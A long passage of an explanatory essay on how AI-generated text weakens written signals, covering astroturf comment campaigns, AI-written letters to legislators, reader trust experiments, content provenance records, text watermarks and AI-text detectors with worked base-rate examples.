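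Finding the fakes also did little good at the time. The FCC made no attempt to prevent the fraud, as Stanford CIS points out, and repealed the rules anyway. In 2021, three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. The campaign needed only a large number of comments, because its purpose, according to the industry's internal documents, was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover".

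### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The best-known recent case comes from the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, compared with fewer than ten comments on most agenda items. A public affairs consultant, Matt Klink, had hired CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform.

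GovTech also ran the *Los Angeles Times* investigation that revealed this, under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but nobody has established that AI wrote the emails or that the emails changed the vote. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI in the campaign, though his company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages.

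It is almost as unclear how many of the supposed senders had agreed to take part. The agency's staff contacted 172 of them and got five replies. Two people confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it. The share of unauthorised letters in the sample could therefore be anywhere from under 2 percent, if everyone who didn't reply had agreed, to 99 percent, if none of them had. About 100 replies would reduce the sampling error to roughly 10 percentage points either way, but at the same response rate the staff would have to contact some 3,400 people. Even then, those who answered might differ from those who didn't.

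Staff noticed other warning signs. Several messages that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick email address, and one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency itself had drafted. The number of emails is a weaker sign, because CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people and could have gathered 20,000 genuine emails if 4 percent of them agreed to write.

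Later accounts of the case overstate the evidence. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), a coalition of local governments tells legislators that the consultant used AI to generate the emails and that "many" of the supposed senders had disowned them, though only three are known to have done so.

People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick had made the "ultimate difference", but he had reason to exaggerate there. Nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so the emails may have mattered, as may any of these other pressures.

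In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate an AI astroturf campaign (CleanTechnica, *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, 2026). Meanwhile, the agency was considering a secure website for comments.

The Bay Area's air regulator was planning to phase out gas water heaters. In spring 2026 its staff recommended waiting another year, after dozens of letters raised concerns about the cost to homeowners. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 of those letters on behalf of the Bay Area Council, a business group. Ten people named as senders told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had sent nothing. One person could write 85 letters in a few days, so AI would have saved the campaign little time, and the serious deception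 was putting people's names on letters they hadn't sent.

Such deception is sometimes easy to discover. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders, their constituents, knew nothing about the emails. Replying takes a minute, but it exposes the deception only if the reply goes to an address that the real person reads.

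### A ban on invented participants

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1159, which forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. Under the text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), people may still use AI for their own comments if they don't send far more than a person ordinarily would.

The law sensibly targets false identities instead of AI-assisted writing. But it would not have covered the fakes of 2017, which needed no AI, and it would not cover the Los Angeles emails if Clevinger is telling the truth. It may also be hard to enforce. Agencies may use verification tools that another California law requires AI developers to provide, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes those tools as covering images, audio and video, so they may not help with emails. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties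 group, objected that officials could not reliably tell which comments came from real people without invading commenters' privacy. At local meetings in California, people may comment under an alias.

AI can also make sincere comments from real people weaker evidence of how much they care. In Britain, Hannah and Paul George created a service called Objector after spending, by their own estimate, hundreds of hours fighting a plan to convert a building near their home. It searches a planning application for grounds for objection, ranks them by likely impact, and writes letters and speeches. A council that receives 200 such letters may well be hearing from 200 real residents, some with good arguments they could not have found alone, but it can no longer assume that each of them cared enough to spend an evening writing.

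### What a letter tells a legislator

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner write in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that legislators have traditionally relied on the effort voters put into writing to them to judge how much an issue matters. They also describe an experiment they ran in 2020. Students wrote letters for and against policies on six issues, such as gun control and taxes, and the researchers gave these to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, as examples. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and compared how often each kind got a reply.

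The AI-written emails got replies only about 2 percentage points less often than human-written ones. If half of all the emails were AI-written, that is about 320 fewer replies. Reply rates were almost identical for emails about gun control and health. The AI-written emails did slightly better on education, though that could be due to chance, and about 4 points worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. A few contained errors that revealed they were AI-written, such as one in which "Rebecca Johnson" introduced herself as a single father.

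Kreps and Kriner treat a reply as a sign that the legislator found the email credible. But a busy office may answer any email that could have come from a voter, because sending a standard reply is easier than dealing with an offended constituent. The experiment shows that legislators didn't filter out AI-written emails, but not that those emails changed anyone's mind. Current models rarely make GPT-3's mistakes, so a repeat would probably find a smaller gap in reply rates between AI-written and human-written emails.

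Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators should rely more on polls and town meetings and less on the volume of mail. Polls would measure general opinion better than letters did, but they are less useful for learning about a problem that affects forty families in one valley. Those families would lose influence if legislators began to ignore letters, and they might stop writing. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, planned a survey experiment to test whether learning about AI-written letters makes people see contacting their representatives as less worthwhile.

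### Do assisted complaints succeed more often?

A company can usually check that a complaint comes from a real customer. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, has forwarded complaints about banks and lenders to the companies, which could look up the customer's account. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2024 AI had helped write about 18 percent of the text in these complaints. AI use was somewhat higher in areas where people had less education.

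In *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Shin, Kim and Shin studied more than a million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and found that those written with AI were more likely to bring the customer relief, such as a refund. This may be partly because people who use AI are more persistent or have better cases, but complaints improved by a language model also did better in the researchers' controlled experiments.

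AI may help people who write poorly, but it may also make weak claims look strong. Suppose a bank receives 100 complaints, of which 60 are justified, and compensates everyone who writes clearly. Before AI, 30 of the justified complaints and 10 of the others are clearly written, so the bank makes 40 payments, 75 percent of them deserved. If AI makes every complaint clear and the bank keeps the same policy, it makes 100 payments, 60 percent of them deserved. The additional payments go to 30 customers with good cases who write poorly and 30 with no case. If the bank checks its records, it can pay the first group without paying the second.

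The success rate rises in either case, so it cannot show which effect is larger. To find out, researchers would need to compare the payments with independent evidence of what happened. Weak claims are least likely to succeed where such evidence exists, as in a dispute over whether a bank charged a fee twice. They have a better chance when a customer describes a promise made in an unrecorded conversation.

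Clearer writing may also remove useful clues. Zhang and Nie (2025), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, surveyed 220 citizens and 214 civil servants in China about messages that AI had modified. They expected AI to make messages clearer and easier to answer, but thought it might tone down the emotion that helps an official judge how urgent a problem is.

### Why sworn statements depend less on prose

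Courts have other ways to deter lying. Witnesses sign statements under oath or under penalty of perjury, so they can be punished for knowingly lying. Suppose a false statement brings a witness 10 units of benefit, takes 1 unit of effort to write, and would lead to 100 units of punishment if he were caught. Lying isn't worthwhile if the chance of punishment is above 9 percent. If AI cuts the effort of writing to nothing, that threshold rises only to 10 percent. An honest witness runs little risk of punishment, so the oath burdens liars more than truthful people, as Spence's theory requires.

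Prosecutors seldom bring perjury cases, so the more immediate risk for a witness who lies is often that the other side will expose the lie and win. In cross-examination, the opposing lawyer asks the witness for details that her statement left out and compares her answers with documents and other people's accounts. A well-written statement won't help her at that point, and it may hurt her if a chatbot added a plausible detail that she didn't notice before signing and can't explain.

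AI could still change a dishonest witness's chance of getting caught. The witness can use it to check his story for contradictions and rehearse his answers, and the other side can use it to search thousands of documents for something that disproves his story. There is little evidence on which side gains more.

Many witnesses are never cross-examined on their written statements, because the parties settle or a judge decides the matter on paper. Victims who tell a sentencing hearing how a crime harmed them are not usually cross-examined either. AI-generated text is a greater threat in these cases, because the court has little to rely on except the statement and the person's willingness to sign it.

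People worried about polished witness statements before chatbots existed, because lawyers have long drafted them for clients. Since 2021, England's business courts have required trial witness statements to be in the witness's own words where practicable, partly because redrafting can alter what a witness remembers. In February 2025, the Supreme Court of New South Wales went further and banned the use of generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references. The court required affidavits to state that nobody had used AI this way. Judges can't reliably detect violations from the prose, so the ban depends on people signing honestly. It also takes away a cheap form of help from witnesses who write badly and can't afford a lawyer.

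Other proposals deal with evidence that AI produces. In August 2025 a committee of the US federal courts published a draft Rule 707 for comment. It would require a machine's analysis to meet the same standard of reliability as an expert's testimony if a party offered it without an expert to explain it. SB 11, a 2025 bill in the California Legislature, proposed that the state's Judicial Council address AI-generated evidence in court proceedings.

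Draft Rule 707 would not apply to a fake email or text message presented as genuine. Under the current federal rules, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that a message is what she says it is, and her own testimony that she received it may suffice. Even a perfect forgery therefore often needs someone to vouch for it under oath, and the other side can question that person and ask for the phone.

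## Do readers discount the right things?

A court can make someone vouch for a disputed message and let the other side question them. Most readers can't do this and must decide for themselves how much to believe. They may trust text as much as before and so discount AI-generated text too little. They may start to doubt everything, including honest work. Or they may move their trust to people and institutions with a reputation to lose. Researchers have found signs of all three, partly because they measured different things.

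### Readers who don't think of AI

The clearest evidence that readers discount too little comes from Zhu and Molnar's *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025). In November 2024 they asked 647 American adults to imagine getting one of four emails from someone called Alex: a thank-you note from a close friend, a nanny's job application, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had produced all four, but the researchers told different groups different things about who wrote them. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence.

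| What participants knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the researchers did not mention AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or AI might have written it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

The scores are in standard deviations from the average rating. Scores for human writers and admitted AI users differed by 1.69 times the typical spread within a group, which is a very large effect. Scores for human writers and writers about whom participants knew nothing differed by 0.07 times that spread, which could easily be chance. Readers cared a great deal about AI use but apparently didn't think of it unless someone mentioned it.

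The participants knew that using AI to write messages was common. About 46 percent had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks, and on average they guessed that 42 percent of Americans had ever done so.

The group that knew AI was a possibility lowered its opinion of Alex, though only a little. If readers weigh the two explanations by how likely each seems, then

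impression when unsure = (1 − *p*) × impression of a human writer + *p* × impression of an AI user

where *p* is the chance they give to AI. Zhu and Molnar's figures put *p* at 19 percent. They consider this too trusting, but for everyday emails it may have been about right. Their participants had used a chatbot for messages on an average of 2.25 days out of 14, or 16 percent of days, and sometimes only for editing. For the cover letter *p* was just 14 percent, which looks low for a kind of writing in which people have more to gain from help. The plainest mistake was made by the people who got no reminder, because they discounted nothing at all.

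Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that a second experiment seven months later, with 654 Americans, produced the same pattern for a social media post, text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile. Heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than anyone else. When they knew that AI had written a message, they judged the sender slightly less harshly, according to the University of Michigan's summary of both experiments. Zhu and Molnar suggest that most people have never admired a message and later found out that AI wrote it. People may also think it worse to wrongly accuse a friend of using AI than to miss that a friend used it.

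Participants in both experiments imagined the situation and had nothing to lose. Employers on Freelancer.com, who were spending their own money, began giving written proposals less weight within months of ChatGPT's release. Molnar told Dolan that his next studies would test whether high stakes make people more alert. Until those studies are done, the experiments are good evidence about ordinary messages in 2024 and 2025, but weaker evidence about hiring.

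### How a penalty for honesty rewards silence

Readers often react strongly when they learn that AI was used. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments in which people such as professors, job applicants and designers either disclosed that they had used AI or said nothing. Those who disclosed it were always trusted less. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that the experiments had more than 5,000 participants. She also reports that students' trust fell by 16 percent when a professor admitted using AI for grading, investors' trust in firms by 18 percent when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers by 20 percent.

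Some of this loss of trust is reasonable. A friend who uses AI to generate a thank-you note has put in less effort, and effort was much of what the note conveyed. But trust also fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its work. Proofreading removes very little of what a letter reveals about its writer, so at least part of the loss looks excessive.

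The penalty for disclosing AI use held whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and a favourable view of technology reduced it but didn't remove it. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a sense that using AI isn't a legitimate way to do the job. The follow-up paper *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* explains this in more detail. People who disclose AI use seem to be working in an unusual way, and therefore seem less committed and less authentic. If so, the penalty might shrink as AI becomes a normal part of work, though nobody yet knows whether it will.

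Exposure by somebody else did more damage than admission. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront may therefore be the better policy. That depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that admitting AI use costs a writer *D* in trust, that exposure costs her *E*, and that the chance of exposure is *p*. She does better to keep quiet if

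*p* × *E* < *D*, or *p* < *D* / *E*

If being caught using AI harms a writer twice as much as admitting it, the writer is better off staying silent when the chance of being caught is below 50 percent. In hiring, that chance is probably far lower, since the recruiters in the Dutch study couldn't tell which letters had been written with ChatGPT's help.

The penalty for disclosing AI use also deprives readers of information they want. Suppose that 40 of 100 applicants use AI and 10 of them say so. An employer who marks down those 10 treats the other 90 as unaided writers, although 30 of them used AI too. The 10 who were honest do worse than the 30 who kept quiet. If applicants learn from this, none will disclose next time, and the employer won't be able to tell who used AI. The 60 who wrote alone can't solve the problem by saying so, because the other 40 can make the same claim just as easily.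 A signed statement didn't stop applicants to the American master's programme from using AI.

People viewed open AI use more favourably than secret use when they compared the two directly (Setionago, 2026, *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*). But an employer reading applicants' letters can't make that comparison. A few applicants admit to using AI and many say nothing, and she can't tell which of the silent ones used it.

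### Suspicion without proof

Readers who suspect AI use without being told about it may suspect the wrong people. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) describes earlier research on the "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less when they believe it is mixed with human writing. A shopper who thinks only some reviews are AI-written will distrust the ones that look fake to her, whereas she would have no reason to single any out if she thought AI wrote them all. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, people suspected human-written reviews almost as often as AI-written ones, so nearly half of that distrust would have fallen on honest reviewers.

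Dibia looked for such suspicion in 863 critical reviews of 78 bestselling books on Amazon, collected in early 2026. A language model picked out reviews that accused a book of being AI-written, and Dibia checked them by hand. There were 38 such reviews, or 4.4 percent. A third of them concerned three books about generative AI. Every other category had accusations too, and gardening had the second-highest rate, at 5.7 percent.

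Some reviewers had good evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, photographs of the wrong plants, or odd pictures in a colouring book. Others only said they disliked the writing, and 7 of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify included no evidence. Two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. A book's subject also seemed to influence readers. Among reviews that strongly complained of shallow content, 13 percent of those for books about AI blamed AI, compared with 4 percent of those for non-technical books. Books about AI may contain more AI-generated text, but an author who writes one without AI is evidently at greater risk of a false accusation.

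The suspicion did little visible harm to sales. Accused books ranked about as high on Amazon's bestseller lists as the others, and the most accused one, a self-published guide to making money with ChatGPT, still averaged 4.1 stars. But the sample included only bestsellers, so Dibia could not see any books that suspicion had kept off the lists. Nobody knows how many of the 78 books contained AI-generated text, so the study can't show how often readers were right, though it does include a few certain cases of misplaced suspicion. The suspicion appeared in 4.4 percent of critical reviews, far from the general distrust that Dennett and Gans feared.

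*Echoes of Doubt* reports an experiment with 897 Canadian adults that tested whether suspicion makes people more accurate. Some participants watched videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. They then called more news stories false, but they were no better at telling false stories from true ones.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a reader rejects 60 percent of false stories and 30 percent of true ones. After a warning, she rejects 70 percent of false stories and 40 percent of true ones. By psychologists' standard measure, her ability to tell them apart is unchanged, and she has only become more willing to call stories false. If 95 of every 100 stories she sees are true, she now rejects 19 additional true stories for each additional false one. General warnings about AI may therefore do more harm than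 good where honest text is still far more common than fakes.

### Who gains from the liar's dividend

A politician caught saying something offensive can exploit this readiness to call things false. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, that tested whether this works. Each participant read about or watched a video of a real, embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. The politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed the story was fake. One version of the claim stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

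After a written report, both versions of the denial raised support for the politician, by about 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations on average. In one experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. Simon, Altay and Mercier had argued that the success of such denials probably depends more on partisanship than on technology. Schiff and colleagues found that blaming opponents raised support most among the politician's own party, by 0.28 standard deviations, but also raised it by 0.17 among supporters of the other party.

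The claim had no clear effect against video in three of four tests. In the fourth, run in November 2022 just after an election, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14. Neither claim reduced people's trust in the media compared with saying nothing.

It is less certain that fear of fakes caused the politicians' gains. In another of the experiments, claiming fakery worked better than apologizing, but its advantage over a plain denial was small enough to be due to chance. Liars may simply benefit from denying things, as they did before anyone worried about AI. Fact-checking could also wipe out the gain.

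Schiff and colleagues had run all five experiments by November 2022, so their participants had little or no experience of ChatGPT. The contrast between text and video still makes sense, because a written report never proved much on its own. Anyone could type a false quotation, while a convincing fake video took skill and equipment. Now that AI makes such videos easy to produce, video may lose the advantage it had in 2022. Written evidence will probably lose less, because readers were already willing to believe that somebody had made it up.

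### What readers of a German newspaper did

When people lose faith in what they read, they can rely more on a source they already trust. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily that employs one of the researchers. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, 94 percent of them subscribers, took one of two online quizzes. One quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked which ones AI had made. The other asked in which countries similar pictures had been taken. People got only 28 percent of the AI questions right and 88 percent of the others, so the first quiz gave them good reason to think fakes are hard to spot.

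Those who took it became more worried about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. They also trusted every news source a little less. Overall, trust fell by 0.05 standard deviations, though the 2025 version of the paper by Campante and colleagues reported a fall of 0.1. On a scale with a maximum of 3, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s score fell by 0.02 from about 2.9, and the tabloid *Bild*'s fell by 0.05 from about 0.8.

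Yet over the next three days they visited the newspaper's website 2.5 percent more often than the people who took the other quiz. That difference shrank after the first week, but after five months about 3 percent of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4 percent of the other group.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which readers choose among sources according to how much error each contains. AI adds error to every source, but a careful newspaper keeps some of it out. Suppose a newspaper starts with 1 unit of error and a social media feed with 3, and AI adds 1 unit to the newspaper and 2 to the feed. The newspaper now has 2 units and the feed has 5. Readers are right to trust the newspaper less than before but prefer it more strongly, because the difference in error has grown from 2 units to 3.

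The result may not hold for text, because the quiz used pictures. Almost everyone who took it already paid for the newspaper, and infrequent readers didn't visit more often afterwards. Nor did people say they would pay more for the newspaper. A survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no effect on worry or trust. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025) describes a larger trial that the same team has since run with about 150,000 subscribers. The trial compares an article on spotting fake videos with an ordinary article and with no email.

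The gain went to a source that already had a reputation, much as employers on Freelancer.com turned to reputation scores. A new newspaper without a reputation would have had little to offer a worried reader.

### Saying, doing and getting it right

| | What the researchers measured | What they found | Response it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Molnar | Stated impressions of an imagined sender | No discount without a reminder of AI | Too little |
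| Schilke and Reimann | Trust in people who disclose AI use | Lower, even when they used AI only for proofreading | Too much, for those who admit it |
| Dibia | Accusations in published reviews, and sales rank | Few accusations, some certainly wrong, and no visible cost in rank | Too much, on a small scale |
| *Echoes of Doubt* | Accuracy in judging news | More suspicion but no better judgment | Too much |
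| Schiff and colleagues | Stated support after a real scandal | Higher when the politician called a written report fake | Too much |
| Campante and colleagues | Stated trust, website visits and subscriptions | Slightly less trust but more use | Moved trust |

The German experiment shows that surveys can mislead. If Campante and colleagues had only asked people how much they trusted the newspaper, they would have wrongly concluded that AI was driving readers away. Most of the evidence for excessive distrust comes from such questions, but people who say they trust a designer 20 percent less may still hire her.

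Trusting too little and trusting too much also seem less opposed than they first appear. Zhu and Molnar's participants didn't think about AI until somebody mentioned it, while the Canadians who watched a warning doubted true and false stories alike. A reminder makes people more suspicious but doesn't help them judge whom to suspect. So in ordinary correspondence, people who use AI without saying so are still trusted as much as those who don't use it, as the debasement view predicts, while people who admit using it or happen to sound like a chatbot are trusted less.

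Readers did better when they had more specific information. Cowgill and colleagues' evaluators knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with, and for those they wanted evidence that was harder to produce. Labels on AI-made content could give other readers the same information, but the penalty for disclosing AI use gives writers a reason to avoid them. In *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, Molnar recommends delivering personal messages by phone or in person.

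## Can AI-made content be marked or detected?

AI companies and camera makers can mark content without relying on writers to say they used AI. They can attach a signed record to a file or hide a pattern in its words or pixels. If text has no mark, detection software can estimate from its style whether AI wrote it.

### Signed records of origin

*Provenance* means a record of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed since. The leading standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include technology companies, news organisations and camera makers. For a photograph, it works like this:

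1. The camera computes a hash, a short code that depends on the whole image. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
2. The camera puts the hash in a record, along with details such as the camera model and the time.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key. A certificate names the key's owner, usually the manufacturer and not the photographer.
4. Editing software that supports the standard adds another signed record, which lists the changes and refers back to the earlier record.
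5. Anyone who receives the file can use software to compute the hash again and check the signature. If somebody has altered the image without recording it, the check fails.

AI companies sign images in much the same way, with a record that names their software as the source. OpenAI began doing so in 2024. But its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that uploading, resizing or converting a file can remove or break the record. A screenshot loses it too, because it is a new file that contains only the picture.

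A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the scene was real, because a camera will sign a photograph of a screen displaying an AI-generated picture. Its reliability as evidence of origin also depends on the signer's security. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image the camera hadn't taken.

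A missing record shows very little at present, because most genuine photographs probably still circulate without one. In 2023, Leica sold the first camera that signs its photographs, and Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, sign theirs by default. But people keep cameras and phones for years, and many websites discard the records.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 photographs are fake and that none of the fakes has a camera's signature. If 1 percent of the 900 genuine photographs are signed, 991 photographs are unsigned, and 100 of those are fake. A missing signature then raises the chance that a photograph is fake from 10 percent to only 10.1 percent. If 90 percent of the genuine photographs were signed, only 190 photographs would be unsigned, and the chance would rise to 53 percent. Early users of signing can therefore prove the origin of their own photographs, but other people's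 unsigned photographs become suspicious only once signing is common.

### How a watermark hides in word choice

People who copy text out of a file leave any attached record behind, so a mark on text has to be in the words themselves. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains how the company marks text from its chatbot, Claude. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After "The weather today was cold and", the words "overcast" and "grey" might be about equally suitable, and a random number normally determines which one the model uses. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. The model still uses only words it might have chosen anyway, and readers can't see a difference, but someone with the key can test whether the word choices match it.

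Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. In a simplified version of that method, a secret key assigns each candidate word a 1 or 0, and a word that gets a 1 in one sentence may get a 0 in the next. The model draws two candidates according to their usual probabilities and picks one with a 1 if it can. If the candidates differ, at least one has a 1 three times out of four. A human writer, who doesn't know the key, uses a word with a 1 half the time.

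Suppose that half of the places in a passage allow a real choice and that the other half have only one sensible word. On average, 62.5 percent of the words in a watermarked passage then have a 1, compared with 50 percent in human writing. The detector counts the 1s and flags the passage if there are too many to put down to chance:

| | 200 words | 400 words |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of 1s in human text | 100 | 200 |
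| Average number of 1s in watermarked text | 125 | 250 |
| Number needed for a flag, if at most 1% of human passages may be flagged | 117 | 224 |
| Share of watermarked passages flagged | about 90% | over 99% |
| Share flagged after someone changes a quarter of the words | about 6% | about 12% |

Editing does so much damage because each hidden number depends on the words before it. The last row assumes that each number depends on the previous four words and that the edits fall at random. A word then still fits the pattern only if nobody has changed it or the four words before it, which is true of 0.75⁵, or 24 percent, of the words.

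OpenAI's tests of its own watermark, textGrain, show the same weakness. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) about psychology and 95 percent of 400-token ones, at a target false-alarm rate of 1 percent. When a quarter of the words were changed, the detection rate was only 17 percent. Detection was also much lower for mathematics, where a writer has less freedom to choose words.

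Watermarks survive rewriting better in longer texts. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* found that people who paraphrased watermarked text tended to leave fragments of the original in place. Even after heavy paraphrasing, about 800 tokens were enough on average to detect the watermark, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. The study tested a different watermark from OpenAI's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a detector still has more text to analyze in a long report than in a cover letter.

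Better watermark designs may also help. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) tested a version of SynthID-Text that also ties the watermark to the meaning of the text. Across four kinds of alteration, it scored an average of 11.1 percent higher than the original on a detection measure that penalizes both missed watermarks and false alarms.

Images have far more room for a pattern. If a key made some of a million pixels slightly brighter and the rest slightly darker, by one step on a scale of 256, nobody would notice. But if brightness typically varies by 50 steps across the picture, the pattern would stand out from chance by about 20 standard deviations, compared with 3.5 for the 200-word passage in the table. SynthID's image version instead uses trained neural networks to place and find its pattern. OpenAI now puts both SynthID and a C2PA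 record in its images, because the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, while the record contains more information.

### What a watermark proves

If a detector finds Claude's watermark in a text, Claude probably worked on it at some point, but the result doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own drafts could end up with an AI signature on their work. Anthropic replies that light proofreading changes too few words to leave a detectable mark. But a translation carries the full watermark, since Claude chooses every word of it.

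If the detector finds no watermark, a person may have written the text, or another company's model may have, since each company has its own key. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists other explanations, such as a very short passage, later editing, or an older model that didn't add watermarks. People can also run a downloadable model on their own computers and leave the watermark out.

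The major AI companies are nevertheless adopting watermarks quickly. Anthropic applies them worldwide, including to many of its older models. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has built SynthID into Gemini and published the code for its text watermark, and that Meta attaches C2PA records to AI-generated media. OpenAI is more cautious. It began introducing text watermarks for ChatGPT in the European Union in October 2026 but left them off by default elsewhere. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

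Few readers can check text for these marks. OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use its text detector, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, the media, fact-checkers, educational organisations and some others. A university might therefore be able to check admissions essays, but an ordinary employer can't check cover letters. Even an employer with access would have to use each company's detector separately, and every additional test would add false alarms.

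People who want to deceive others with AI-generated text also have a reason to remove its watermark. The watermark will still catch those who are careless or don't mind being found out. An honest photographer, by contrast, benefits from keeping a camera's signature on a photo. Elizabeth I's officers created similar incentives when they stamped a greyhound on the worst base shillings and a portcullis on better ones. Holders of the worst coins would gladly have removed the stamp, while holders of the better coins wanted to keep theirs.

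### Judging finished text

AI-text detectors such as Pangram look for habits of style, so they need no key. Anthropic gives the example of models' frequent use of the word "quietly". A positive result therefore shows only that a text resembles what AI usually produces. People can also write that way, especially if they read a lot of AI-generated text, and a model can avoid some of its habits if the user asks.

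How far to trust a positive result also depends on how common AI-written text is among the texts being checked. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written ones. If *b* is the share of essays that AI wrote, then

share of flags that are wrong = 0.01 × (1 − *b*) / [0.01 × (1 − *b*) + 0.95 × *b*]

For 10,000 essays, this gives:

| | 20% of essays AI-written | 2% of essays AI-written |
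|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 1,900 | 190 |
| Human-written essays flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Total flags | 1,980 | 288 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 4% | 34% |
| The same, if the detector catches only half of AI-written essays | 7% | 49% |
| The same, if it wrongly flags 5% of human-written essays | 17% | 72% |

In the first four rows, the detector is equally accurate in both columns, but a flag is much weaker evidence where cheating is rare. A university that acted on every flag in the right-hand column would accuse 98 honest students along with 190 dishonest ones. A negative result is more reliable in this example. Even if AI wrote 20 percent of the essays, it would have written only 100 of the 8,020 unflagged ones.

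Detectors differ widely in how often they wrongly flag human writing as AI-written. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61 percent of these essays, but they rarely flagged essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors of the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words.

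The best detectors have improved greatly since then. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, wrongly flagged at most one in 200 human-written passages and still caught nearly all the AI-written ones. The commercial detector that Isley and colleagues used on admissions essays also flagged almost none of the essays written before ChatGPT. It therefore probably doesn't falsely accuse many of that programme's applicants, a lot of whom are international, but this doesn't show that other detectors are equally fair or that a detector will keep up with new models.

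Even a low error rate per text can add up when each applicant submits several. The programme that Isley and colleagues studied asks for five essays. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written essays, and its mistakes are independent, an honest applicant has nearly a 5 percent chance of at least one false flag. In practice the mistakes probably cluster, because the same person writes all five essays in a similar style. Fewer applicants would then be falsely flagged, but those who were would often have several flagged essays, which would look like strong evidence of cheating.

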